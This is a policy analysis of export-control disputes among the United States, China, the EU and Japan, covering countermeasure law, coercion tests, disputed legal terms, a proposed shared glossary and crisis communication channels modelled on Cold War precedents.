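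These conditions restrain export controls less than they seem to, because a state needs the law of countermeasures only if its response would otherwise be illegal. An unfriendly but lawful act, such as cancelling a visit, need not respond to a prior wrong or be proportionate. If every government may judge for itself what its security requires, as the United States argues, then almost any export control is lawful, and a state can answer one with another without having to justify it as a countermeasure.

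WTO members have agreed to take complaints that another member has breached trade law to the WTO, and to retaliate only with its permission. Because the appeals system is blocked, a member that follows this procedure may never get permission. This gives governments a strong incentive to label their retaliation a security measure.

### The European test for coercion

The EU set out its own procedure in the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. Under the regulation, a foreign government engages in economic coercion if it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. Officials also consider how severe the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, and whether the foreign government is pursuing an internationally recognised concern.

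This definition separates controls used to press another government for a policy change from those that are not, although both restrict exports in the same way. The United States did not demand a policy change from China when it imposed its original chip controls, so an equivalent measure against Europe would probably not count as coercion. The ethane restrictions would count, because they were meant to make China release rare earths. A government could also make a security control coercive by offering to lift it in exchange for a trade concession.

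The European Commission normally has four months to examine a case. EU governments then have about eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. If they find coercion, the Commission tries to negotiate, and it normally has up to six months to determine whether a response is needed. The response may include tariffs, export controls or limits on investment and public contracts, but may not exceed what is proportionate to the injury.

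The full procedure could take a year. The purpose of China's ban on Nexperia's exports fits the definition well, since Beijing wanted the Dutch government to reverse its order over the company. But China began to exempt shipments within a month, long before the Commission would have had to finish its examination. The slow timetable gives the two sides time to settle and may deter a government planning a long campaign, but the procedure is too slow to help a factory with three weeks of stock.

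### China's legal tools

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 has a much lower threshold. It allows countermeasures when Chinese officials decide that a foreign state has breached international law to contain or suppress China, imposed discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations, and interfered in China's internal affairs.

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two sets of regulations that took effect immediately. Decree 834, published on 7 April, protects supply chains. Its Article 15 lets authorities investigate foreign companies that suspend dealings with Chinese ones "contrary to normal market-trading principles" if this harms or threatens China's industrial security, according to White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations*. Decree 835 followed on 13 April and deals with foreign laws that reach into other countries.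 Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the two decrees as a selective expansion of tools that China had been developing since 2020.

Under China's Decree 835, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026), officials consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the conduct it covers has an "appropriate connection" with the foreign state, and whether it harms Chinese interests. If they declare the measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help carry it out without permission. Foreign companies that promote or take part in the measure may lose access to Chinese trade, investment and data, and Chinese companies may sue those that comply with it.

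A German toolmaker, for example, could face penalties in the United States if it keeps servicing a Chinese chip factory in breach of an American rule, and penalties in China if it stops. Beijing can therefore retaliate against the company instead of the government that wrote the rule, which makes it even harder to judge whether the response is proportionate. The regulations set no deadlines and do not require warning the foreign government. They also set no explicit ceiling on the response, and the closest they come to one is a right to take "corresponding" measures.

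On 30 April, Treasury Secretary Bessent protested to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the "provocative extraterritorial regulations" had a chilling effect on global supply chains, but he announced no response, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *China, US economic chiefs raise complaints in 'candid' call* (2026). He Lifeng complained about recent American restrictions in the same call. Two weeks later Trump was in Beijing for a summit. Washington evidently did not regard the regulations as grounds for retaliation, or did not want to say so before the visit.

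Around the same time, MOFCOM ordered Chinese companies to disregard American sanctions on purchases of Iranian oil. It used its older 2021 blocking rules, according to *Trade ‘n Tech Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington. In August China applied Decree 835 to the EU. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reported that the justice ministry banned everyone from assisting a European investigation into subsidies for the retailer JD.com because investigators had demanded information located in China. The demand for information was enough for China to use a law that many companies had expected it to use against sanctions.

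Decree 835 contains the beginnings of a shared test. China claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China, and it uses the same phrase to judge foreign laws. If the American content threshold goes too far, so does China's much lower one. The decree also allows China to settle overlapping claims through treaties or consultations. Washington could use Beijing's wording to propose talks on how close a connection must be.

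### China's controls on Japan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a "survival-threatening situation". Under Japanese law, such a situation would allow Japan to use force in support of an ally. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused.

On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users or for military purposes, and to anyone else whose use of them would strengthen Japan's armed forces. The ban took effect immediately, and MOFCOM warned that it would also hold companies in third countries liable if they passed such goods on to Japan. It justified the ban by citing China's national security and non-proliferation duties, and said that Takaichi's remarks had hinted at military intervention and grossly interfered in China's internal affairs.

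Japan's foreign ministry protested the same day and demanded that China withdraw the ban. It said that a measure aimed only at Japan departed significantly from international practice and was unacceptable. Japan also maintained that its policy on Taiwan had not changed, in effect denying that it had provoked the ban.

CSIS reports that rare-earth shipments fell 78 per cent in the first two months, although MOFCOM said that civilian trade would not suffer. A ban confined to military users could hardly have caused that fall, because Japan's carmakers and electronics companies use far more rare earths than its arms makers do. Officials may have applied the clause on military strength broadly or slowed civilian licences, or exporters may have held back shipments to avoid trouble. The totals do not separate these causes, and over so short a period they may also reflect earlier stockpiling.

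The published ban distinguished between military and civilian users, but the fall in trade suggests that this distinction did not hold in practice. Tokyo had to decide whether to respond to the limited ban that was announced or to the drop in shipments, which looked close to an embargo.

Trade law would probably excuse part of the measure. Article XXI expressly covers goods that supply a military establishment, so China could defend its refusal to sell to the Japanese armed forces. Its refusal to sell to civilian buyers would be harder to defend. A panel would probably treat a dispute over a prime minister's answer in parliament as a political difference, not an emergency, especially since China and Japan maintained diplomatic relations and most of their trade. China could reply that a threat to fight over Taiwan is inherently a military matter. That argument has some force because the 2019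 ruling counts heightened tension as a possible emergency.

China would find it harder to defend the ban as a countermeasure. It would have to show that Takaichi's remark was an unlawful threat of force or unlawful interference, and Japan could answer that she had described a conditional response to an attack that has not happened. China did call for a retraction during the two months before it acted, but the ban took effect immediately, which left no time to negotiate over it.

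The answer is clearest under the European definition. China restricted trade after demanding that Japan's government retract a policy statement, which is close to a textbook case of coercion. Beijing could object that it wanted only to deny its goods to a potential enemy. If so, a retraction should not affect the controls, because it would not weaken Japan's armed forces.

### Why harm is hard to match

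Even if Japan had established that China was in the wrong, it would have had to decide how strongly to retaliate. Trade statistics appear weeks after the shipments they record, and companies can run on stockpiles for months. A government that responds at once therefore has to guess the damage, but if it waits for the figures, it may retaliate when the other side is already easing the restriction, which can look like a new attack.

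The value of the blocked goods is also a poor guide to the harm. Suppose one country withholds $10 million of magnets and the other's factories lose $500 million of production as a result. WTO arbitrators would normally start from the $10 million of lost trade. Under the law of countermeasures, the injured country could argue for something closer to $500 million. If it then blocked $500 million of goods that the first country could easily buy elsewhere, it would do very little harm, and each government could honestly believe that it had been the more restrained.

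Japan could have restricted photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that Chinese chip factories buy mostly from Japanese companies. That would have targeted a comparable weakness, but it would also have hurt the Japanese producers and given China another reason to replace them. Japan depends on China for a wide range of goods, so it had more to lose from a second round of restrictions.

The control would also harm other countries. CSIS expects American supply chains, which rely on Japanese processors, to suffer significantly if the disruption lasts. If the United States also retaliated, China would face two responses to one control, and together they could be disproportionate even if each was proportionate.

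Governments often do not try to match the original measure when they retaliate. On 5 August 2026 China answered a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies with tighter export controls on drones and their components, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and the listing of six American organisations, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). An American official would struggle to tell which countermeasure answered which restriction, or what Washington would have to withdraw to end them.

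A government can make its response easier to judge by naming the measure it is responding to, using a measure from the same category, and promising to lift it when the other side lifts the original. The two measures may still do unequal harm, but both sides can check whether each measure is in force, even though they can't check each other's estimates of the harm.

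## Disputed terms and the case for a shared glossary

Two governments that promise to lift their measures together need to mean the same thing by "lift". The American Affiliates Rule is suspended and has no effect for now, but Chinese exporters still need a licence to supply the 16 American organisations whose restrictions Beijing has "suspended". Other terms have caused more trouble, partly because American, Chinese and European law define them differently or not at all.

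### The same words in three legal systems

| Term | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Civilian uses plus military, terrorist, mass-destruction or "law-enforcement-related" ones | Civilian uses plus military ones, or a contribution to "military potential" | Civil and military purposes, including help in making weapons of mass destruction |
| National security | No definition in the export control statute | Sovereignty, unity, public welfare, development and "other major national interests" | Each member state's own responsibility |
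| Military end user | Armed forces, national police, intelligence bodies and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses | No general definition | The dual-use regulation looks at military use, not the user |
| Sanction | "Sanctions" | "Countermeasures" for its own, "unilateral coercive measures" for other countries' | "Restrictive measures" |

"Dual-use" comes closest to a shared term, and the three definitions give much the same answer for missile parts or machine tools. They differ on less obvious items. A police fingerprint scanner can be dual-use in American law even if it has no military use, and "military potential" could cover much of heavy industry. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by American experts, defines dual-use by civil and military applications and leaves out the police and terrorist uses in the American statute.

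Washington and Beijing differ less in what they mean by "national security" than their statements suggest. Congress did not define the term in the American export control statute, but wrote that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing. China's 2015 National Security Law includes sustainable economic development in national security. Either government can therefore defend an economic advantage as a security matter. In November 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security", as Xinhua reported, but Chinese law uses the concept at least as broadly. SIPRI notes that some governments think China has not adequately explained the reasons for its own new controls.

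The differences over military end users affect ordinary sales. Suppose a company wants to sell a Chinese army hospital a type of server covered by the American rule on military users. That rule requires a licence because the hospital belongs to the armed forces. The European test for countries under an arms embargo depends on whether the buyer will use the goods to make or maintain weapons, which a hospital keeping patient records will not do. China's notices against the United States and Japan refer to "military users" without defining the term, so a Chinese exporter has to guess how officials would treat a Japanese army hospital.

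Even "export" has two meanings within Chinese law. Cui Fan, the trade law professor whose account Geopolitechs translated, explains that an export must cross the border under China's older technology trade rules, but that under its export control law, giving technology to a foreigner inside China is also an export. American law has a similar rule, but European law generally requires the technology to leave EU territory. An engineer who shows a foreign colleague a controlled design may therefore need a licence in Shanghai or California but not in Munich.

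The words for sanctions mostly express approval or disapproval. *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, described American tariffs as "coercive" and China's response as "necessary countermeasures". At the UN, China and many developing countries use "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised, which include most European ones. The EU defines coercion as pressure to change its policies, though its own sanctions usually aim to change the policies of others. The EU would defend its sanctions as responses to breaches of international law, and China defends its countermeasures the same way.

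### What counts as a new control

The word "new" has damaged the truce more than any other term. After the Madrid talks in September 2025, Treasury Secretary Bessent seems to have said that the United States would keep its existing technology restrictions but add no more, according to Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact*. The two sides published no text of such a promise, and they have since disagreed about whether Washington kept it, much as they did after Geneva.

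| American measure | American reading | Chinese reading |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on Huawei chips, May 2025 | Explains a rule that already applied | A further attack on Chinese chips, a day after a settlement |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Closes a loophole in an existing list | Restricts many thousands more companies |
| Guidance on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, May 2026 | Confirms an existing licence requirement | Another discriminatory measure |
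| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Closes a loophole that China was exploiting | Breaks the two sides' common understandings |

One test of whether a measure is new is whether a sale that needed no licence the day before it took effect needs one the day after. For example, a Malaysian company that is 60 per cent owned by a firm on the Entity List might want an American laser for its own factory. BIS had long warned that a company acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed firm would probably break the rules, as the risk-intelligence firm Kharon points out. But this company is buying for itself, so its parent's listing did not restrict the sale until the Affiliates Rule, which makes the rule new by this test. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) notes that the rule brought export controls into line with a 50 per cent rule the Treasury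 already used for financial sanctions. That explains why BIS chose the threshold, but it does not change the result of the test.

The remote-access rule was new by the same test. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called it a "new rule" and said that it closed loopholes China had been exploiting "for years". Both descriptions can be correct, because a restriction can be new even if it addresses a long-standing problem.

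Guidance is harder to judge because it can change a company's legal position while the regulations stay the same. American law forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone broke the export rules in making or supplying it. Before May 2025, a data centre in Malaysia that used Huawei's Ascend chips could plausibly say that it knew of no such breach. BIS then announced in guidance that making or supplying the chips had probably involved one, so the data centre could no longer claim ignorance.

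Even Americans disagreed about the 2026 guidance on subsidiaries. Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reported that lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new curb. But Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed. If it had, the guidance stopped sales that companies could reasonably have thought lawful; otherwise, it only repeated the law. A spokeswoman for China's commerce ministry told the United States to "stop discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), but the ministry did not address this question.

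The day-before test would bind China as well. China's November 2026 robot controls would count as new, although Beijing could reply that they apply to every country and that a promise to Washington covers only measures aimed at the United States. The test also favours China in one respect, because it does not detect a slowdown in licensing, and Washington has accused China of slowing rare earth licences. American negotiators would therefore want "new control" to include changes in licensing practice, which are much harder to observe than new rules.

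### One magnet, several codes

Even when they agree that a control exists, the two governments have trouble comparing what they restrict. For example, a neodymium magnet for an electric car's motor, with a little dysprosium added for heat resistance, falls under code 1C905 on China's dual-use list. The American list and the EU's Annex I use codes of the same form, and "1C" means materials in all three systems. But neither Western list has an entry for an ordinary magnet of this kind, which in the United States would be EAR99, the class for unlisted goods. An American official would have to write a new entry to match China's restriction.

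Customs codes cannot replace a shared glossary because the categories countries have in common are too broad. Nearly all countries share the first six digits, and 8505.11 covers every permanent magnet made of metal. A magnet with no dysprosium or other controlled element needs no licence under China's April 2025 rules, but it has the same six-digit code as one that does. If Chinese exports under that code fall by half, the international figures do not show how much of the fall is in controlled magnets. Countries add their own digits for finer categories, but these do not match from one country to the next.

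Broader categories are even less informative. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office divided trade with the United States by two-digit customs chapter. Chapter 85, electrical machinery, made up 24 per cent of China's exports to the United States in 2024 and 11.1 per cent of its imports from there. That chapter covers the magnet, loose AI chips and mobile phones.

A table matching the codes would help, and governments have built parts of one. China's rare-earth notices give customs codes for reference. The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain went further with a joint list of goods to keep from Russia, which uses 50 six-digit customs codes. Those codes cover many harmless products, which probably mattered little to governments that wanted to stop almost all such trade. A table for the United States and China would also need a technical description on each line,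 such as "contains dysprosium". The two governments could agree on what an item is without accepting each other's reasons for controlling it.

### What earlier glossaries achieved

Nuclear scientists made the most thorough attempt at a common vocabulary. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese group of arms control scientists had been meeting for almost 20 years when they began the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* in 2006. The Chinese side proposed the first list of terms, and the two groups published about 1,000 in 2008. They simply translated most of them. When a word had one meaning in one language and several in the other, they wrote a joint definition. When speakers of the same language used a word differently, they listed the different meanings and agreed on a translation if they could.

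According to the National Academies, this work led to an official glossary by the five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. China coordinated the glossary. The 2015 edition had 227 terms, and the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) added 60 more. The five governments stated that the glossary had no legal status and did not change the meaning of any term in a treaty or national law.

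The governments also left out harder terms that the scientists had included. Li Bin, a Chinese nuclear expert, pointed out that the 2015 edition did not cover the difference between deterrence, which uses nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo, and compellence, which uses them to change it. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reported that he also found "arms race" and "threat" missing. In his view, Americans see a threat where an actor is both able and intending to do harm, while China counts any potentially dangerous situation as a security challenge. The scientists' glossary had entries for both deterrence and compellence, but neither is among the three terms defined in the strategic policy section of the official 2022 edition.

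Some countries without nuclear weapons complained that the official glossary reused many existing definitions and lacked vocabulary about disarmament. According to the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), an official from one of the five replied that reusing them reaffirmed earlier work. The reply has some merit, since a government that accepted a definition in 2015 will find it awkward to dispute it later. But the definitions that all five already used were the least likely to cause a misunderstanding.

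For more than a decade, American and Russian attempts at a joint cyber glossary stalled on the word "cybersecurity", which the Russians regarded as inseparable from the wider subject of information security. A team from the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University got past this by treating "cyber" as a part of "information". They agreed on 20 terms in 2011, according to the EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*, and on 20 more by 2014, according to *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* by Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues (2014). A Russian leader of the project said in the EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* that the team wanted useful "political" definitions without scientific arguments. Even with these definitions, Americans and Russians writing jointly on Russia Matters later still wanted clearer cyber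 terms and a better understanding of what would trigger retaliation.

In the most recent project, American and Chinese experts on AI and national security wrote separate definitions rather than trying to agree on shared ones. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, each published their own in August 2024. At a meeting in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

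The Brookings definition of unintentional escalation would be useful for export controls with a small change. It covers an increase in military activity that crosses a line the other side considers significant, when the state responsible did not intend or did not expect to cross it. With "export restrictions" in place of "military activity", the definition could apply to the May 2025 guidance on Huawei chips, if American officials did not foresee Beijing's reaction.

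It is hard to name a crisis that any of these glossaries eased. They show that experts can define many terms in two years, but that governments accept fewer and less contentious ones, even when the glossary is not binding.

### Is the vagueness deliberate?

A sceptic would say that the two governments understand each other well enough and keep their terms vague on purpose, as diplomats often do. When the United States and China established relations in 1979, the English text of their communiqué said that Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used a word that usually means "recognises", and requiring a shared definition might have prevented the agreement.

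The trade truce may also have benefited from vague wording. Because "new control" had no agreed meaning, Beijing could believe that American restrictions would stop, while American officials could tell Congress that they had conceded nothing on security. Vagueness can also make a control more powerful, as when some American companies cut off customers that the Affiliates Rule may not have covered.

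Vague terms helped the governments reach a truce but made it harder to keep. Licensing officers and exporters constantly have to decide what a control covers, whereas officials do not have to apply the word "acknowledges" to a shipment every day. Each decision can reveal that the two governments never agreed, as happened in 2025 within a day of the Geneva statement and within two weeks of the Madrid talks. Some of the companies that stopped trading out of caution were American, so the vagueness hurt the United States too.

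A glossary would make it easier to prove that a government had broken its promise, though it would not stop a government from doing so knowingly. This is one reason a government might refuse to sign the glossary.

### Terms the two sides could agree on

Governments can define some procedural terms without agreeing on much policy. They could define "notice" as a written text that one government delivers to a named office of the other. A dated receipt would then have settled whether China gave the United States notice of its October 2025 rare-earth rules.

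The definition of "suspension" needs to specify exactly when a suspension ends, which rules apply in the meantime, and whether the old rule returns automatically. In its November 2026 notice, BIS wrote in one place that it was suspending the Affiliates Rule "through" 10 January 2027 and in another "until" that date. An exporter shipping on 10 January could read the notice to mean either that the rule was still suspended that day or that it was back in force.

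The American and Chinese governments have both used a 50 per cent ownership threshold to define "affiliate". The American rule adds listed owners' stakes together, but China's October 2025 rule did not mention doing so. They could keep different rules, as long as each government stated how it counts owners' stakes.

The definition of "end user" mainly needs updating for cloud computing. American regulations define it as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre receives them and the Chinese company uses them remotely. A separate term such as "remote user" would make clear which of the two a rule covers.

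"Security" and "coercion" differ from the other disputed terms because defining them would decide the dispute. Washington would lose its main argument for restricting chips that go to civilian buyers if it accepted a narrow meaning of security, and Beijing would concede much of that argument if it accepted a broad one. The two sides could instead follow the nuclear scientists and the AI experts and publish each government's meaning of these words next to the other's. A Chinese official who reads that Washington counts technological leadership as part of its security may still object to a chip rule, but will be less likely to mistake it for a bargaining move.

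"New control" lies between these groups. A general definition would reopen the whole argument, but negotiators could list the acts that a promise covers: additions to the Entity List, ownership rules, guidance, letters to individual companies and changes in how officials decide licences. The United States would probably insist on keeping its right to list companies caught smuggling, and China would probably insist on keeping its discretion over rare-earth licences. They could write those exceptions into the truce itself, making them part of the bargain, unlike the definitions in the nuclear powers' glossary.

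## Crisis channels between governments

A glossary is little help to an official who has a few hours to interpret a foreign rule and nobody to ask. For example, if BIS publishes a rule on a Friday evening without making clear whether it stops American software updates at a Chinese-owned car-parts factory in Hungary, suppliers will suspend deliveries on Monday as a precaution, and by then MOFCOM will be drafting a response.

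To prevent that, the Chinese official needs the name and number of someone in Washington who answers at weekends. That person needs the authority to explain what the rule covers, and preferably to pause it for the factory while the two sides check. Without that authority, they can only promise to pass the question on. The answer needs a deadline, because a government that hears nothing for a week will assume the worst. Licensing staff should also be on the call, since few diplomats know how BIS adds up ownership stakes.

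Governments also have to keep the channel open when relations are worst, which is when they are most tempted to close it. CSIS's *Don't Blink* reports that the United States and China had more than 90 channels of communication, most of which went dormant during Trump's first term.

### The existing economic channels

| Channel | Who runs it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China export control exchange (2023) | Enforcement officials, at assistant secretary level | Explain rules and arrange inspections |
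| EU–China special channel (2025) | Trade and licensing officials | Speed up rare-earth licences |
| US–China Board of Trade (2026) | Trade officials | Discuss tariffs on non-sensitive goods |
| US–China AI incident channel (2026) | Not announced | Send alerts |

None of the four seems to have a published deadline for answering a question.

The channel closest to this subject is the exchange that Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, agreed on in Beijing on 28 August 2023. Officials first met the next day. The US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* called the exchange the "export control enforcement information exchange" and said it was meant to reduce misunderstanding of American security policies. MOFCOM (2023) omitted the word "enforcement" and said that each side would explain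 its own system and pass on companies' concerns. China wanted to discuss the controls themselves, although the United States had agreed to talks about inspections and smuggling.

Raimondo told reporters, "We are not compromising or negotiating in matters of national security" (McDonald, 2023, *U.S., China agree to talk export controls, but make no concessions*). *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reported that she refused a Chinese request to lift some of the technology restrictions during the same visit.

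The exchange did deal with a practical problem. American officials visit Chinese buyers to check that controlled goods are where the exporter said they would be, and they need MOFCOM's help to get in. In September 2024 Matthew Axelrod, who led the American side, praised China's improved cooperation on these visits, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But BIS had already reported better cooperation before the exchange existed, and a deadline it announced in October 2022 probably did more to bring that about. If a buyer's government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes purchases harder, and after another 60 days it could add the buyer to the Entity List. A week before Raimondo's trip, BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List because it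 had completed their checks.

Raimondo expected several more meetings in person, but there is little public record of them. When she and Wang spoke again after November 2023, the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Minister of Commerce of China* promoted a separate working group on commercial issues and did not mention the exchange. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to "give full play" to the exchange, according to Export Compliance Daily's *First US-China Commercial Working Group Talks Tariffs, Export Controls*, which suggests that they had not been doing so. Neither government seems to have announced its end. In October 2025 China said it had used the bilateral export control dialogue to give notice of its rare-earth rules, so some version apparently outlived the Biden administration. If that notice never reached the US Trade Representative,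 Jamieson Greer, the channel was open but did not reach anyone who could act on it.

Inside Trade's *Former officials* reported that former Commerce Department officials had predicted limited benefits for the United States from the 2023 exchange and disagreed about whether to start it at all. The exchange began one rank below an earlier attempt, the US-China High Technology Working Group. Crowell & Moring's *U.S.-China High Tech Trade* (2009) reported that an acting under secretary and a vice minister met companies before the group's fourth meeting, due in autumn 2009.

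In November 2025 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, described a "special channel" in which European and Chinese officials reviewed rare-earth licence applications together and fast-tracked some of them. By then, European companies had filed about 2,000 applications and China had approved just over half, according to *EU, China created special channel to ensure rare earth supplies, commissioner says* (Hagagy, 2025). It is impossible to tell how many of those approvals resulted from the channel without knowing the approval rate before it opened. China was also easing supplies to several customers at the time.

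The EU and China were still working on rare-earth licences in the summer of 2026, even after China had imposed export controls on European companies over arms sales to Taiwan. MOFCOM's *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (2026), issued on 29 June, noted "positive results to date" from their Export Control Dialogue, without giving figures, and made export controls one of four subjects for further work. The two sides also agreed to exchange trade data through a joint monitoring mechanism, which could help them tell a slowdown in licensing from a fall in demand. The weakness of the special channel is that China decides who gets priority and can take it away.

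Japan's experience is more discouraging. It set up an export control dialogue with China in November 2023. The MOFCOM bureau that runs Chinese export controls attended the second meeting, in Shanghai the following May, according to *Second Meeting of the Japan-China Export Control Dialogue* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The two ministries also held joint sessions where companies could question officials, and promised to keep their controls from impeding normal trade. Japan therefore had named officials and technical staff in place when China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military in January 2026. They could explain the ban, but MOFCOM's licensing bureau was very unlikely to pause a measure that responded to the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

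### The Board of Trade and the AI channel

The US-China Board of Trade has more political support than any of these dialogues, but it deals with less sensitive goods. USTR (2026) announced it as a way to manage trade continuously and asked the public which "non-sensitive" products should get lower tariffs. *US-China tariff plan covers $30 billion each way* (IANS, 2026) reports that the governments approved lists worth about $30 billion on each side in September, though the lower tariffs had not yet taken effect. Chips and rare earths are highly sensitive, so a dispute over either would start outside the Board's remit.

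The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the Board altogether. In its *Comments to USTR Regarding the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism*, ITIF argues that Beijing uses dialogues to delay, and cites a joint commission on commerce that the two countries ran from 1983 to 2016. Congress's auditors counted 184 commitments from that commission between 2004 and 2014, of which only 17 per cent, or about 31, had a timetable. This is a strong argument against asking a committee to reform the Chinese economy. But a crisis channel only has to get a question answered by a set date, and for that purpose the auditors' finding is mainly a reason to put deadlines in writing.

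ITIF also points out that China has used ordinary goods, such as Australian wine, to punish other governments. Whether a good is sensitive is therefore a poor predictor of where the next crisis will start. The Nexperia crisis, for example, was over simple car chips.

In practice, the two countries have managed their worst disputes through a few senior people. Under Biden, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dealt with China's top foreign policy official, Wang Yi, through what *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) calls the strategic channel. It helped to arrange the leaders' summit of November 2023. Since the Geneva talks of May 2025, Bessent and Greer have dealt with He Lifeng. The officials in both channels had ample authority, but the first channel ended with Biden's term. The second is run by trade negotiators, whose answer to a question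 about one licence may depend on what they are seeking at the time in talks on other goods, such as soybeans.

The newest channel is for AI. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", "SI" being the administration's term for AI. China's State Council announced the same channel but used "AI" instead of "SI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. As of 17 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds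 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes an incident that such a line might have to handle. It cites a CNN report that American forces began preparing to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an AI-generated analysis had wrongly found nuclear parts on board. A senior analyst stopped the operation at the last moment. The commentary suggests that this near miss may have led to the channel, but notes that neither government has connected the two. It also raises the unsettled question of whether each side decides alone what is serious enough to report, which any export control channel would also face.

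### What the hotline could and could not do

Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was not actually a telephone. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took most of a day to pass through the American embassy, the coding machines and the translators. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August.

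The United States and the Soviet Union chose teleprinters for their hotline because a written message gives the reader time to think and reduces the risk of a misheard word. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. The cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Operators sent test messages every hour so that they would find any faults before a crisis.

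US and Soviet leaders first relied on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On the fourth day Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could only guess their purpose until that message arrived.

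Export controls often raise the same difficulty, because a foreign government can read a new rule within minutes and still misjudge its purpose. A channel for export controls would use the same written messages, regular tests and each side's own language. Its users would need a different rank, because a president can explain why aircraft are in the air but is unlikely to know whether a rule covers a particular subsidiary.

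### Rules for ships that sail too close

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following, blocking and occasionally hitting each other. In May 1967 two Soviet destroyers scraped the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on successive days. The navies wanted to keep watching each other without starting a war by accident, and in May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement.

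The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement governed how ships behaved, not how many either navy had or where they could sail on the high seas. It barred captains from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships and from shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, and it required them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close to one another. Each side would normally broadcast three to five days' warning of exercises that might endanger shipping. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, partly because captains would have argued about the measurements.

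After an incident, the injured side complained through the naval attaché in the other's capital, with photographs and ships' logs if it had them. Once a year, officers from the two navies met, mostly out of the public eye, to review each incident. Nearly all of them had commanded ships, so they could agree fairly quickly on what a captain should have done. Dangerous encounters became much less common. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut most other military contacts.

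The arrangement lasted for several reasons. Both navies ran the same risk of losing a ship, so neither was doing the other a favour. The meetings were so technical that cancelling them would have made a poor political gesture. An officer could also admit that a captain had behaved badly without conceding that the ship should not have been there. BIS and MOFCOM could likewise discuss a badly explained rule without discussing whether China should have advanced chips.

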